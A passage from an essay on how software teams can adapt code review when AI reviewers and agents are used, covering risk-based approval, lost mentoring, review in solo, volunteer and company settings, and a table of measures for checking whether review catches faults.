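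Correcting "recieve" to "receive" on a help page needs little review. The team can merge the edit without a human reader if the spelling and link checks pass, the page builds, and an AI reviewer confirms that only the spelling changed. An error would do little harm and take a minute to fix. But changing the refund period from "14 days" to "30 days" on the same page alters a promise to customers, so the person responsible for refunds has to approve it. A rule that assigns reviewers based only on which file changed would treat both edits the same way.

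### Replacing what people learned from review

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents felt a loss of mentoring and 19% did not. Respondents were more evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing, a difference that could be due to chance. One interviewee hesitates to fully automate a review agent because reading changes is "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

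*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' writing about review to build a theory that careful review develops the skill to review, so reviewers who do it shallowly get worse at it over time. That is plausible, but opinions can't show how fast the skill declines or how much the decline matters.

Teams have other possible substitutes besides the early design discussions that Laycock favors. They can hold a walkthrough, in which the author explains a finished change to colleagues and answers questions. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) considers having people review prompts as a way to mentor junior engineers, because a prompt shows how its author understood the problem. Kamalı and colleagues suggest looking for lessons in past reviews.

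There is little evidence on how well these work. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) found that knowledge transfer occurs both when two people program together and when one person works with GitHub Copilot. This supports pairing as a way to learn, but the study concerns writing code rather than reviewing it, and an assistant can't pass on team history that nobody recorded. Walkthroughs also take a lot of time, since a one-hour session with six people uses six hours of work. A team could save them for the few changes each month that alter how the program works, such as the new payment retry, and let a junior engineer lead the questions.

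### Solo developers, volunteers and large companies

Osmani would set the amount of review by how much harm a fault could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A solo developer whose project has no users can rely mostly on real tests and an AI reviewer. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, a post sponsored by CodeRabbit, Beck says a developer working alone with AI still has two reasons to review code, which are to check that it does what the developer meant and that the program stays simple enough for both person and AI to change. Beck misses a partner who pushes back, and calls CodeRabbit's tool a "very thorough checklist that can read code". A solo developer who takes card payments has more at stake and may want to pay someone to read the payment code.

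A volunteer project can't order anyone to review, so it has to limit what reaches its maintainers. It can ask for a stated purpose, test results and a manageable diff before anyone reads the code. Osmani has AI sort incoming pull requests into those that look safe, need work or carry high risk, then personally decides what to merge. Osmani also cites a study of 33,707 pull requests by agents, which found that about 28% were merged almost instantly but agents often abandoned a change after subjective feedback. So a maintainer could ask one short question and wait for a useful answer before writing a detailed review.

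A large company can pay for reviewers' time, but it has old code that many people need to understand. It can send risky changes to the people who know that code, and it can count reviewing in performance evaluations. If it rewards only merged pull requests, engineers have a reason to neglect reviewing other people's changes.

### How to tell whether review works

Newman and colleagues warn that targets for lines of code, number of pull requests or review speed can encourage the wrong behavior, and that AI makes such targets trivial to game. A team needs several measures together:

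| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, separate from reading time | Whether there are enough reviewers | It also falls when people approve without reading |
| Share of AI comments that lead to a fix | Whether the comments are worth reading | It leaves out faults the AI missed |
| Serious faults after release, by type of change | What got past every check | Some take months to appear |
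| A second review of randomly chosen changes | Roughly what share of faults review catches | Both reviews can miss the same hard faults |
| Number of people who can explain and repair each part | Whether knowledge is spreading | People overestimate what they understand |

The second review is the most direct test. Suppose an experienced engineer reads 50 randomly chosen changes as their authors first submitted them, without seeing the original comments, and finds ten real faults. If the original reviews caught eight of those, their recall was about 80%. True recall is probably lower, because some faults are hard for any reviewer to find. Ten faults are also too few for a precise estimate, but a team that repeats the test every quarter can see whether recall falls as review gets faster.

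For the last measure, a practical exercise is more reliable than asking people how well they know the code. The shop could put a fault in the payment retry in a copy of the program, then see whether an engineer who didn't work on that part can find and repair the fault without help from the author or the agent.
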